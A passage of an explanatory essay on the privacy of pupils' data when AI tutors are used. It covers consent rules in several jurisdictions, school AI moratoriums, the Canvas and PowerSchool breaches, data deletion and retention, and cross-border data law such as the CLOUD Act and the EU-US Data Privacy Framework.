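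Under the Commission's original version of the proposed Digital Omnibus, companies could rely on their "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for using personal data to develop AI. They would have to weigh those interests against the person's, but would not need consent. The proposal says that a child's interests weigh heavily. Parents would still have less control than under COPPA, which requires separate parental consent for a third party to train AI on a child's data.

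### India's line at 18

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child. A company needs a parent's verifiable consent to handle a child's data, so a 17-year-old preparing for university entrance exams can't sign up for an AI tutor on her own. The act also bans tracking children, monitoring their behaviour and targeting advertisements at them. Building a learner model arguably counts as monitoring behaviour, in which case even a parent's consent would not make it lawful.

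Under the rules that the Indian government issued in November 2025, schools and other educational institutions don't need parental consent, and may track and monitor pupils, for their educational activities or for the safety of enrolled children. The exemption is for institutions, so a company that sells a tutor directly to families may not be able to use it. The rules gave organisations eighteen months to prepare, so the duties on consent and tracking start in May 2027.

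India therefore has the highest age limit and one of the broadest exceptions. The laws differ most on consent for a teenager using a tutor at home, and least on consent for a child whose school has chosen the tutor.

| Law | A 12-year-old signs up at home | Her school requires the tutor | A 15-year-old signs up at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | A parent must consent | The school may consent for parents, for educational use only | COPPA doesn't apply |
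| FERPA | FERPA doesn't apply | The school may share records with the company without consent | FERPA doesn't apply |
| GDPR | A parent must consent, if the company relies on consent | A public school usually relies on its public task | She decides in France; a parent decides in Germany |
| India's act, once in force | A parent must consent | The school may monitor her for education without consent | A parent must consent |

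### How free a school is to refuse

In most of these cases, the school decides for the family. Its consent can protect a child only if the school is informed and free to refuse, and events in American schools since August 2026 have cast doubt on both conditions.

In August, for example, Google switched on Gemini in Classroom. Google told Education Week (2026) that it had announced the plan in a June blog post, which gave schools time to prepare, and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. But Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* notes that Google didn't ask schools first, and that several administrators learned of the change only afterwards. An administrator's failure to object is poor evidence of agreement if they didn't know about the change.

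On 2 September the two largest American school systems restricted pupils' use of AI. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), from the New York City Mayor's Office, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from the age of two up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. It affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's pupils. At most 50,000 high-school pupils may take part in five supervised pilots. In one, maths classes use a step-by-step coach called Edia for up to 20 minutes a week. There are exceptions for pupils who are still learning English and for assistive technology for pupils with disabilities, so the girl with dyscalculia might keep her tutor.

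Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026) describes the city's earlier draft policy, from March, which would have left most decisions about pupils' use of AI to individual teachers. After a backlash, the schools chancellor admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". The final policy covers all software in which pupils use generative AI, wherever the model runs. As worded, it also bans local tutors, even though they might send no data to anyone.

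Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI for pupils of every age. K-12 Dive reports that pupils aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after a course in digital citizenship. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the restriction covers an estimated 378,000 pupils and surprised school board members as well as parents. Lightspeed filtering software now blocks anything it classes as an AI tool on the district's Chromebooks. On a personal device, the block applies only while the pupil is signed in to her district profile. Many parents welcomed the decision, but the district had not asked them about it, and it would not have asked them about a new tutor either. A parent who wanted her child to keep using an approved tool at school could not opt in.

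In November Google announced that it would reverse the August default. Phillips (2026), in *Designing responsible AI for learning*, presented this as a change to the controls schools have over Google's products. Schwartz (2026), in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*, quotes Google's reason, that schools should control AI in their classrooms. Google said it had listened to "schools, teachers, leading researchers, and policymakers", a list that does not include parents or pupils.

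A setting that stays off until someone turns it on is closer to real consent than the August default was, but Search remains a problem. LA School Report's *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools* (2026) explains that a school can refuse Gemini and keep Search, but can't have Search without also getting AI Overviews (generated summaries above the results) and AI Mode (which answers in conversation).

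A school that refuses the AI summaries loses less than some headlines suggested. *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (Ross, 2026) points out that the school keeps Google Classroom, Docs and Drive, and its pupils can use another search engine. The district would then have to check that engine's AI features and privacy terms. But many schools have built their lessons around Google's products, and changing a tool that every pupil uses daily takes money and staff time that a district may not have. A small district could reasonably decide that accepting the summaries is easier than contesting them.

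Google gives a technical reason. Its head of education, Chris Phillips, told the New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" (ABC News, *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access*, 2026). Ross replies that this explains why Google bundles the two but doesn't show that it couldn't offer a search engine without generated answers. At a 13 November meeting of the Los Angeles school board's AI committee, its chair, Kelly Gonez, called the announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage" (Merod, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*, 2026). By the following Monday, AI Overviews had disappeared from searches on the district's devices, which is some evidence that Google can offer search without them.

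The district seems to have used a third-party tool, and Fairfax County in Virginia has reportedly written its own plug-ins to do the same. So schools can hide the summaries and keep the results. That doesn't prove Google could easily stop generating them, and a workaround stops working if Google changes the parts of its pages that the filter relies on. Los Angeles calls its measure temporary and says it is meant to keep pupils' experience "age-appropriate and safe".

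The matter was unsettled in early December. CBS News' *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account* reports that Chicago is blocking generative AI on pupils' accounts despite the threat to Search. Other districts are considering dropping Google's products altogether unless they get a permanent way to switch the AI off. The new controls will start in January 2027, according to LA School Report, and Google has promised schools more detail before then. The Los Angeles committee next meets on 9 December and must give the board its recommendations by the end of the school year.

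This argument is mostly about whether AI harms learning and only partly about data. It bears on consent because these districts are the largest buyers of school technology in the country. If Los Angeles has to use a filter to get a search page without AI, a district with 2,000 pupils has little chance of negotiating a tutor's privacy terms with the same company.

### Whether schools should decide for parents

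The practical case for school consent is strong. Instructure, a company that makes learning software, found that American school districts used an average of 2,739 different digital tools each in the 2023–24 school year. No one child uses them all, but reading the privacy notices for just thirty tools, at twenty minutes each, would take a parent ten hours per child, and many of the notices would change before the year ended. A district can employ someone to read them. It can also ask for changes, which a parent faced with an "I agree" button can't do, and it can adopt terms negotiated by others, such as the privacy standard that the teachers' union agreed with Microsoft.

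Requiring consent from each family also causes problems in the classroom. If one family in twenty refuses consent or forgets to return the form, about 72% of classes of 25 will contain at least one child who can't use the tutor. The teacher then has to plan two lessons or abandon the tutor for everyone. Forgotten forms are probably most common in families with little time or little English, so the requirement could deny some children help that their parents would have gladly accepted.

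Choosing an AI tutor that collects pupils' data is less like choosing a textbook than supporters of school consent suggest. They point out that schools already choose textbooks and teaching methods without a vote from every household, but a textbook doesn't send its publisher a record of what a child writes in it. Teachers are trained to decide how to teach fractions, but deciding which companies may hold a record of a child's disability requires different knowledge. The people who make that decision also bear few of its consequences. Their school gets a cheap or free tutor this year, but a leaked record may affect the child for decades.

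Parents also know things that a school doesn't. A mother who has moved to escape a violent former partner has good reason to keep her daughter's name and school out of as many databases as possible, and she may not want to tell the school office why. A district that decides for all its pupils doesn't take account of her situation unless it lets her refuse without giving a reason.

A school's power to agree to data collection for teaching is narrow, and it doesn't make the school the parents' agent for everything in a company's terms. In 2024, families in Kansas sued IXL Learning, which makes practice exercises, over its use of their children's data. The company argued that by accepting its terms, the schools had also bound the parents to private arbitration, so the parents couldn't go to court. A federal judge in California rejected the argument.

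Schools are better placed than parents to vet tools and negotiate contracts, but parents are more likely to notice when their own child is an exception. A school could therefore approve a tutor for everyone, tell parents plainly which companies receive what data, and let any family refuse without giving a reason or facing a penalty. Refusals could still divide the class, and how much that matters depends mainly on how good the alternative is. If a child whose parents refuse can do the same exercises with a tutor that runs on her own laptop and sends nothing to a company, the teacher needs only one lesson plan, and that version may not require anyone's consent.

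## Security, deletion and reuse: what happens to stored records

A parent or school that agrees to a cloud tutor relies on the company's promises to keep the pupil's records safe, delete them when it no longer needs them, and use them only for teaching. A thief can steal the records despite the company's best efforts, and a court can forbid the company to delete them. The company could also put the records to a new use without anyone outside noticing.

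### How attackers got into Canvas

Canvas is a learning management system, a website where teachers set work and pupils hand it in and message their teachers. It belongs to Instructure and has more than 30 million active users, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). In April 2026 a criminal group known as ShinyHunters copied user data from Canvas. In a webinar for customers, Instructure explained how the group did this. On EdTech, a newsletter about education technology, summarised the explanation in *A Technical Deep Dive Is Not a Crisis Response*.

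Besides its contracts with schools, Instructure offered teachers free accounts. On 22 April the attackers used one to send the company's help desk a support ticket with code hidden in a linked file. In this technique, called stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code where a website will later display it, and the browser of anyone who opens that page runs the code as if it came from the website. When a customer service representative opened the ticket on 25 April, the code ran with the representative's access rights, which were much wider than a teacher's. From 28 April the attackers used those rights to request data through Canvas's APIs. Instructure noticed on 29 April and had shut them out by the next day.

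This did not require a mistake by any school. Even if a district had required strong passwords and trained every teacher to spot suspicious emails, the attackers would still have got in through the help desk of a company the district had no power to inspect.

On 6 May Instructure told customers that Canvas was fully operational. The next day the attackers used a second flaw of the same type, in the discussion feature, to display a ransom note on roughly 300 accounts. Instructure says it stopped this attack after about ten minutes and that no data left the system. It took Canvas offline anyway, during exam season, and Reed Smith reports that dozens of institutions postponed or cancelled finals. Instructure's head of security said in the webinar that the second flaw had let the attackers "sidestep our earlier fix". On EdTech reasonably takes this as a sign that the company had fixed one flaw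 without looking properly for others like it.

### What the attackers took

Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026) lists the data involved in the incident as usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment information and messages. The Utah System of Higher Education's *Instructure Data Incident Public Notice* (2026) adds student ID numbers. Instructure found no sign that the attackers had taken course content, submitted work or passwords.

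The messages matter most. Instructure's *Incident Fact Sheet* (2026) states that none of the affected fields "are intended to include" health information, grades or disciplinary records. A message box isn't intended for these, but a pupil who misses a test may well use one to tell her teacher that she was in hospital. Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026), from the US Department of Education, acknowledges that some messages may incidentally contain identifying information. 404 Media's *'The Biggest Student Data Privacy Disaster in History'* says they could include "medical circumstances, accessibility accommodations, disputes, sexual assault allegations".

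No public evidence shows that the stolen data included conversations with an AI tutor. The messages on Instructure's list are those Canvas users sent each other. Many schools connect outside tools to Canvas, and these could include a tutor. The security firm that Instructure hired found no sign that the attackers had moved from Canvas into the company's other products, but On EdTech points out that the webinar didn't address whether the attackers could have reached the connected tools.

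In January 2026 two security researchers found that Bondu, which makes talking AI toys, had left more than 50,000 transcripts of children's chats open to anyone with a Google account. Its website for parents and staff didn't check who was logging in, so no break-in was needed to read them. Bondu closed the gap when the researchers reported it.

### Where the figure of 275 million comes from

Most headlines put the number of Canvas victims at 275 million, a figure that comes from the attackers. They were demanding a ransom, so they had an obvious reason to exaggerate. OPB's *Deal reached with hackers to delete data* (2026) reports that the group, ShinyHunters, threatened to leak data on that many people at nearly 9,000 schools. The group also claimed to have "several billions of private messages", according to TechRepublic's *Canvas Breach May Put 275M Users, 9,000 Schools at Risk*, which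 noted that Instructure had not confirmed the scale.

The number then appeared in official statistics. Wisconsin DATCP's *Data Breaches* (2026), the state consumer protection agency's public list, gives "Reportedly 275 million users" for Instructure and lists the number of Wisconsin residents as unknown. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) took the figure from that list, so one unverified claim makes up about 80% of its total of 343 million for all the American breaches it recorded in the first half of the year. The report explains that it counts exposures of personal information rather than unique people, so somebody whose data leaked twice is counted twice.

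The claimed figure is about nine times the number of active users. When the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) opened an investigation, it referred to the "tens of millions" who rely on Canvas. Both figures may be right if the larger one includes former students and people with accounts at several institutions. Reed Smith cites a press report that the attackers had taken 231 million unique email addresses. If that is right, old accounts probably explain most of the gap, since few people have nine addresses. Most of those affected would then have stopped using Canvas before the attack, and Instructure or their schools could have protected them by deleting their accounts.

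Not every customer lost data. Instructure reviewed the stolen files and told one American university that it had not been affected (University of Puget Sound, *Resolution Canvas Outage May 2026*, 2026). The breach affected about 160 British universities to some degree, but the damage there appears to have been limited (Scroxton, *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage*, 2026).

### The ransom and what it bought

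On 11 May, a day before the attackers' final deadline, Instructure announced that it had reached an agreement with them. It said they had returned the data, supplied "shred logs" to show that they had destroyed their copies, and assured it that nobody would extort its customers. OPB reports that the company gave no details, including whether it had paid. Reed Smith writes that it had paid. The U.S. Department of Education (2026) wrote to Instructure on 12 May that it was concerned because it understood the company had agreed to pay a ransom. The department added that FERPA violations had likely occurred.

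A shred log is a program's record of what it has erased. At best it shows that somebody erased one copy, and anyone can copy a stolen database before running the program. Instructure concedes in its fact sheet that there is "never complete certainty" with criminals. Reed Smith adds that ShinyHunters is a loose group, so even if the negotiators keep their word, other members or buyers may not.

By June a federal judge in Utah had combined 33 lawsuits over the breach (Mealey's, *Utah Federal Judge Consolidates 33 Education Data Breach Complaints*, 2026). In August the court appointed lead lawyers, including one from the firm CSKD (2026), and divided the litigation into three tracks, including one for individual users. The official response was thin. Michael Klein, who coordinated state leaders after the attack, says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Between a Breach and a Hard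 Place* (2026) that a lack of federal capacity left him feeling like "one person holding together a sector".

### PowerSchool had already paid

The PowerSchool breach was a recent reason to doubt the shred logs. PowerSchool makes student information systems, the databases in which schools keep pupils' enrolments, contact details and medical alerts. In December 2024 a teenager broke in using only a contractor's username and password, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *60 Million Reasons to Rethink Vendor Management*. PowerSchool paid a ransom and received a video that supposedly showed the thieves deleting the data. Five months later, somebody used the same data to demand money from individual school boards in Canada and the United States. The intruder, a 19-year-old student named Matthew Lane, later went to prison for four years.

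The count is uncertain here too. The institute puts it at more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, while Bloomberg Government's *KKR, Instructure Sued After Canvas EdTech Tool Data Breach* gives nearly 50 million students and teachers together. There is less doubt about what was stolen, which Wisconsin DATCP lists as names, contact information, dates of birth, limited medical alerts and Social Security numbers. The list does not include tutoring conversations, but a birth date and a Social Security number are more useful to an identity thief, and a child may not discover the fraud until she first applies for credit.

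PowerSchool had advertised "the highest security standards", a phrase the Texas Attorney General quoted when he sued the company on behalf of more than 880,000 Texan children and teachers. Canadian regulators asked what schools had done to check such claims. Alberta Information and Privacy Commissioner's *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (2025) reports that both provinces' investigations found some or all of the school bodies had left necessary privacy and security terms out of their contracts. These bodies had no effective way to check PowerSchool's safeguards, such as whether support staff needed more than a password to log in. They also let those staff keep remote access to pupils' records when there was no fault to repair, and they lacked adequate plans for a breach.

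The commissioners asked provincial governments to help schools negotiate and to give them technical advice, which seems more realistic than expecting each school board to audit a multinational software company. But better contracts would not have been enough. Newfoundland and Labrador's Information and Privacy Commissioner found some weaknesses in the contract but concluded that the main problem was PowerSchool's failure to do what it had already agreed to (*Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001*, 2026). The province's education department, which was responsible for the data, had no adequate way to notice this failure.

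Such attacks have continued. In October 2026, *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, 2026) reported a data theft involving the Educational Testing Service, which helps to run California's standardised tests. The state requires pupils to take these tests, so families had little say in whether the company held their children's data.

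### Records that nobody needed any more

The Newfoundland report also covers deletion. The stolen student records went back to 1995, so a child who started school that year at five was about 34 when the thief took her records. The stolen records included 244,917 numbers from the province's public health insurance plan. The commissioner found that the education department had no legal authority to collect or keep those numbers, and told it to remove them.

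Keeping a record longer gives thieves more chances to steal it. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 2% chance of a serious breach in any year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one breach is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If five companies each hold a copy of the record, as they easily might after one message to a cloud tutor, the chance rises to about 64%. If all five delete their copies after a year, it falls to about 10%. These calculations assume that breaches are independent, which isn't quite true of companies that share a subcontractor.

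Deleting records takes work, while storing them costs little. When a pupil presses "delete", an app typically hides the chat at once and removes it from the main database days or weeks later. Copies stay in backups until those expire. The tutoring company must also pass the instruction on to every other firm that holds a copy. Deleting the accounts of pupils who have left is even easier to put off, because those pupils are no longer there to ask for it.

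In late 2021 an intruder broke into the systems of Illuminate Education, whose software schools use to track grades, attendance and behaviour. The intruder used the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier, and reached the records of about 10 million students, including health-related information. Under an FTC order made final in 2026, Illuminate must delete personal information it doesn't need, publish a schedule that explains why it keeps each kind of data and when it will delete it, and run a proper security programme. The order carried no fine, though New York, California and Connecticut had collected $5.1 million from the company in a separate settlement.

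For children under 13, the amended COPPA rule now imposes similar duties on every operator, whether or not it has had a breach. An operator may keep a child's personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose it was collected for, and never indefinitely. It must publish, in its online privacy notice, a written policy that gives the purpose, the business need for keeping the information and a time for deleting it. The rule also requires a written security programme, with a named employee in charge and a risk assessment at least once a year. Before passing children's information to another company, an operator must get written assurances that the company will protect it. Operators had until 22 April 2026 to comply.

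The rule bans indefinite storage but sets no maximum period. A tutor company could keep chats until a pupil leaves school, arguing that teachers want to see her progress from year to year. To object, the FTC would have to argue that a learner model serves that purpose just as well without the chats. The GDPR also sets no fixed period, but it limits storage to what the purpose requires.

Two earlier cases suggest what the FTC considers unreasonable. In its complaint against Edmodo, the virtual classroom company, the FTC said that in 2020 Edmodo held data from about 36 million student accounts, of which only about a million were in use. In 2023, Amazon paid $25 million in a case over its voice assistant, Alexa. The FTC and the Justice Department alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, and that when parents asked it to delete them, it kept written transcripts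 of what the children had said. Amazon had said it kept recordings partly to improve its speech recognition. A company that trains its own models can always give a similar reason, so the limit on retention depends on whether regulators are willing to reject it.

### When a court forbids deletion

A court can prevent a company from deleting records even when the company wants to. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that chats which users had deleted might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise delete. These included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy commitments, but the objection failed.

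The effect on a pupil depended on the type of account behind her tutor.

| Account | Did OpenAI have to keep deleted chats? | Who might be using it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes | A teenager doing homework on her own phone |
| API without a zero-retention agreement | Yes | A small tutor company that rents OpenAI's model |
| API with a zero-retention agreement | No | A tutor company that negotiated for one |
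| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | A university that bought accounts for its students |

Zero retention means that the model provider computes the answer and stores neither the question nor the reply. Customers with zero-retention agreements were unaffected because there were no logs to keep. A small tutor company without such an agreement could have promised parents in good faith that it deleted chats after a month, and deleted them from its own servers, while OpenAI held copies because of a dispute about newspaper articles.

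OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The chats it had already set aside remained under legal hold. In November the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The order shows that a court can make a company hand stored conversations to its opponents in a lawsuit, although this sample came from chats between late 2022 and late 2024 and so did not include the deleted ones.

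Courts routinely order companies to preserve evidence, and a fair trial often depends on it. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure doesn't apply where a company needs the data for legal claims. An honest promise to delete records therefore has to include an exception for court orders, and neither the company nor the parent can know in advance when it will apply.

### New uses for old records

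Reuse is harder to detect than theft. ShinyHunters announced its theft because it wanted money, but a company that finds a new use for pupils' messages has no reason to publicise it.

A lawsuit in federal court in Chicago alleged that PowerSchool, which owns Naviance, a website where American high-school students research universities and careers, had let an analytics company called Heap record students' activity and communications on the site. The defendants denied wrongdoing and settled, so no court decided whether the tracking was unlawful. SoftwareSeni's *The Class-Action Wave* gives the settlement as $17.25 million. Instructure faces a broader accusation in a suit from March 2025, a year before the breach. The plaintiffs say it collected, shared and made money from the personal information of millions of school-aged children, according to *Class Action Lawsuit Claims Instructure Illegally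 Monetizes Student Data* (2025). Better security would not address this allegation, because it concerns Instructure's deliberate business practices.

Much analytics code runs in the student's own browser, where anyone with the right tools can watch what it sends. Outsiders can't see what happens on a company's servers, so they often learn about it only from someone who worked there. In 2024 a former employee of AllHere, which had built a chatbot called Ed for the Los Angeles schools, said that the software put pupils' personal information into prompts that didn't need it and shared it with outside companies against the district's rules. By then the chatbot had been running for only a few months and AllHere had collapsed. If a school's supplier goes out of business, there may be nobody left to carry out even a good contract.

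### The teachers' union standard

The strongest recent promise about reuse is in the standard that the American Federation of Teachers and Microsoft agreed in September 2026 and Anthropic has since adopted. The standard bans the use of student data for product development, whereas many education contracts let a supplier improve its product with what pupils type. The ban would rule out the argument Amazon made about its speech recognition.

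The ban on training has an exception for data that could help protect students. There is a good reason for this, since a safety filter will probably recognise a child in distress better if its developers can train it on messages from distressed children, who don't write like the adults in most training text. But these are also the messages that a child would least like a company to keep. The invented pupil's sentence about her mother in hospital is far more likely to be useful for this purpose than her mistakes with denominators. How narrow the exception is in practice depends on who decides that a message could help, and on whether the company may use it only in the filter or also in the model that answers.

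It is difficult to check whether a company has obeyed a ban on training. An auditor can ask which datasets went into a model, trace their origins and look for student accounts among the sources. This works if the company keeps good records and shows the auditor all of them. Testing the finished model is less conclusive. If it repeats a pupil's private sentence word for word, it was probably trained on her chat, but a model can learn from many chats without repeating any of them.

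The word "binding" also overstates how certain a pupil's remedies are if the promise is broken. Normally, a third party such as a pupil can enforce a contract only if the parties that made it intended that. A regulator may be more useful to her. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, and it has sometimes gone beyond fines. In 2022 it made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy any models or algorithms built with data it had unlawfully collected from children through its weight-loss app. Its order against Edmodo contained a similar requirement. Destroying a large language model would cost its developer far more than a typical fine, which makes the threat serious but may also make a regulator reluctant to carry it out.

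The standard also binds only the companies that accept it, and covers only their voluntary actions. It can't stop a thief, and as a private agreement it doesn't override a court order to preserve evidence. Because it covers AI in schools, it is also unlikely to help the many pupils who do their schoolwork with a chatbot on a personal account.

### Data that a company never had

The Utah colleges' notice about Canvas reassures readers that the attack did not affect any institutional data the colleges had never sent to Instructure. The colleges could say this without an investigation, because it was true however good or bad Instructure's security had been.

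A company that stores a pupil's chats can misuse them even if it promises not to. That promise can fail because of a careless employee, a change of owner, a bankruptcy, a theft or a court order. A company that never received the chats has none to lose, sell or hand over. The messaging service Signal demonstrated this in 2016, when a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded information about two phone numbers. Only one belonged to a Signal user, and Signal could supply only the dates when that person opened the account and last connected, because it had designed the service to store almost nothing else.

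If a tutor runs on a pupil's laptop and the app doesn't send her conversations anywhere, its maker has no copies to hand over, much as Signal can't hand over its users' messages. There is also no central archive that could be exposed through one hidden line of code. Someone who steals the laptop may still get her chats, but not those of pupils at thousands of other schools.

This applies only to the tutor. A school needs to identify its pupils, so it will keep their names, enrolments and medical alerts in a system like PowerSchool's whichever tutor they use. If every pupil in North America had used a local tutor in 2026, the Canvas attackers would still have taken the same usernames and messages to teachers. But a local tutor avoids adding another archive to those schools already have. That archive would be unusually revealing, since pupils may tell a tutor things they wouldn't write to a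 teacher.

Whether a company is unable to expose pupils' chats or has only promised not to also depends partly on time. Once a cloud company erases a chat, it can no longer expose it, so if it erases each chat after a day, a thief can steal at most a day's worth. But the maker of a local tutor can release an update that starts uploading conversations, and a laptop that installs updates automatically will run it the same night. Parents can't inspect a cloud company's servers to check that it has deleted chats, but an expert can monitor what a laptop sends over the network before and after an update.

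## Data sovereignty: whose law and whose control

In 2025, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats, and her order also affected users who had never been to the United States. People who object to this often appeal to data sovereignty. Governments, schools, parents and Indigenous peoples all use the term, but they want different things from it.

### Who claims control

Data sovereignty refers to whose law governs data and who can decide how they are used. A government that claims it usually means that its own courts, and not foreign ones, should be able to order a company to hand over or delete data about its residents. A school wants to decide what a company does with its pupils' records, wherever the company keeps them. A family wants to see its child's records, move them to another service or have them erased.

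Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that an Indigenous people, as a group, has the right to govern data about its members, land and culture. In the late 1990s First Nations in Canada summarized it as ownership, control, access and possession. The claim goes further than individual consent. Suppose a tutor company wants to publish the average maths score of a school on a First Nations reserve. The average identifies no child, so the GDPR and COPPA largely don't cover it, and every parent might agree to its release. A newspaper could use it for a story about failing children, which would affect families the company never asked. Under the First Nations principles, the community decides whether the score is published. The principles are less clear about what happens when a family disagrees with community leaders.

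Data sovereignty is also different from privacy, which concerns who learns what about a child. If a government kept every pupil's chats on its own servers and read them all, it would have full legal authority over the data, but the pupils would have no privacy from it. Conversely, a family can store an encrypted backup in a foreign data centre and keep the only key, so the contents stay private even though the backup is held under foreign law.

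Data residency is the physical place where data are stored. Some countries prescribe it by law. Since 2015, for example, Russia has required companies to store Russians' personal data on servers in Russia. The GDPR sets conditions for sending data out of Europe but doesn't require anyone to store them there.

### A tutor hosted in Frankfurt

Suppose a twelve-year-old in Cologne types the sentence about fractions, dyscalculia and her mother in hospital into a cloud tutor that her school chose. An American company runs the tutor on servers in Frankfurt and advertises that it stores pupils' data in Germany.

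| Notion | Question | Answer for this tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Data residency | Where are the data? | In Frankfurt, unless a subcontractor keeps a copy elsewhere |
| State authority | Whose law governs them? | German and EU law, but also US law, because an American company controls them |
| Institutional control | Who decides their use? | The school, as far as its contract and the settings allow |
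| Family control | Can her parents see or delete them? | Yes in law, if they can find out who has to answer |
| Privacy | Who can read them? | The tutor company, some of its subcontractors and perhaps her teacher |

The advertisement answers only the question about residency.

### The CLOUD Act

American investigators in a drugs case obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the Stored Communications Act, the law behind the warrant, didn't cover data stored abroad. Congress changed the law in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that the change left the Court with nothing to decide.

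The new law was the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. The relevant provision, in govinfo's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires providers to disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. If the company can access the girl's messages, it must therefore comply with a valid American warrant for them, even though they are stored in Frankfurt.

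The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) defends the CLOUD Act, arguing that it gave investigators no new powers, since they still need a judge to find probable cause that an account contains evidence of a specific crime. It adds that many other countries, including Denmark and France, claim the same power over companies under their jurisdiction, and that the act doesn't extend to foreign companies outside American courts' jurisdiction.

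A government that objects on grounds of sovereignty is objecting to who decides on access to the data, however rarely that power is used. American police are very unlikely to want a Cologne pupil's tutoring chats, but a US warrant for them wouldn't need a German judge's approval, and the school might never hear of it. In June 2025 Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval, though he said this had never happened.

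Article 48 of the GDPR allows a company to send personal data out of the EU in response to a foreign court order only if the order is based on an international agreement or the transfer has another legal ground. The tutor company could therefore receive an American order that it can't obey without breaking European law. The other half of the CLOUD Act is meant to prevent such conflicts. It lets the United States sign agreements with other governments, as it has with Britain, in which each side lifts its legal barriers to certain orders in investigations of serious crime.

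The European Commission proposed a different remedy in June 2026. Its Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four tiers of sovereignty. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that American companies can't meet the act's standards for sensitive government work because they are subject to the CLOUD Act. A maths tutor may not count as such work. The American government is resisting such measures. TechCentral's *US pushes back* (2026) reports that Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, sent diplomats a memo telling them to counter foreign concerns about the CLOUD Act. EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026) dates the memo to 23 November and says diplomats have until 19 December to raise the subject.

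### When European data may go abroad

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. If the tutor company's German subsidiary runs servers in Frankfurt and an engineer at the American parent company opens a log on them from the US, that counts as a transfer even though no one moved a file. A company can therefore keep a promise to store data in Germany and still transfer it abroad every day.

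The simplest legal route is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that another country offers protection "essentially equivalent" to Europe's (Bird & Bird, *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*). Data can then go there without further safeguards. Without such a decision, companies mostly use standard contractual clauses, which are written by the Commission and bind the recipient to European rules. Since 2020 the sender has also had to check whether the destination country's law would override the clauses. Exceptions exist, such as when a person explicitly consents to the transfer, but they are too narrow to cover pupils' daily homework.

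The EU's adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework by publicly committing to its rules, and the FTC enforces those commitments. Europeans who believe that American intelligence agencies have misused their data can take a complaint as far as the Data Protection Review Court. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

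The framework is the third of its kind. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts how the EU Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor agreement in 2015 and the Privacy Shield in 2020, on the grounds that American surveillance didn't meet European standards of privacy and redress. Safe Harbor had lasted fifteen years and the Privacy Shield four. Max Schrems, who later founded the campaign group noyb, brought the complaints behind both rulings.

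Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, then challenged the current framework. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, notes that he also sits on the board of the French data-protection authority but sued in a personal capacity. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, rejected his case on 3 September 2025, and he appealed. The official notice, Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), lists four grounds:

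- The rules for appointing and dismissing the judges of the Data Protection Review Court don't make them independent enough.
- The legal text that set up the review court is not the kind that can establish a proper tribunal.
- American agencies can collect Europeans' data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or another authority.
- The President can secretly change the purposes for which they do so.

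The Court of Justice hasn't ruled yet. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, called the framework "politically fragile" even after the first court ruling upheld it.

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework became more fragile on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President could remove a member of the FTC without cause. EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* counts 259 places where the adequacy decision relies on the FTC and concludes that the framework has collapsed. In July, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, asked the Commission to review it.

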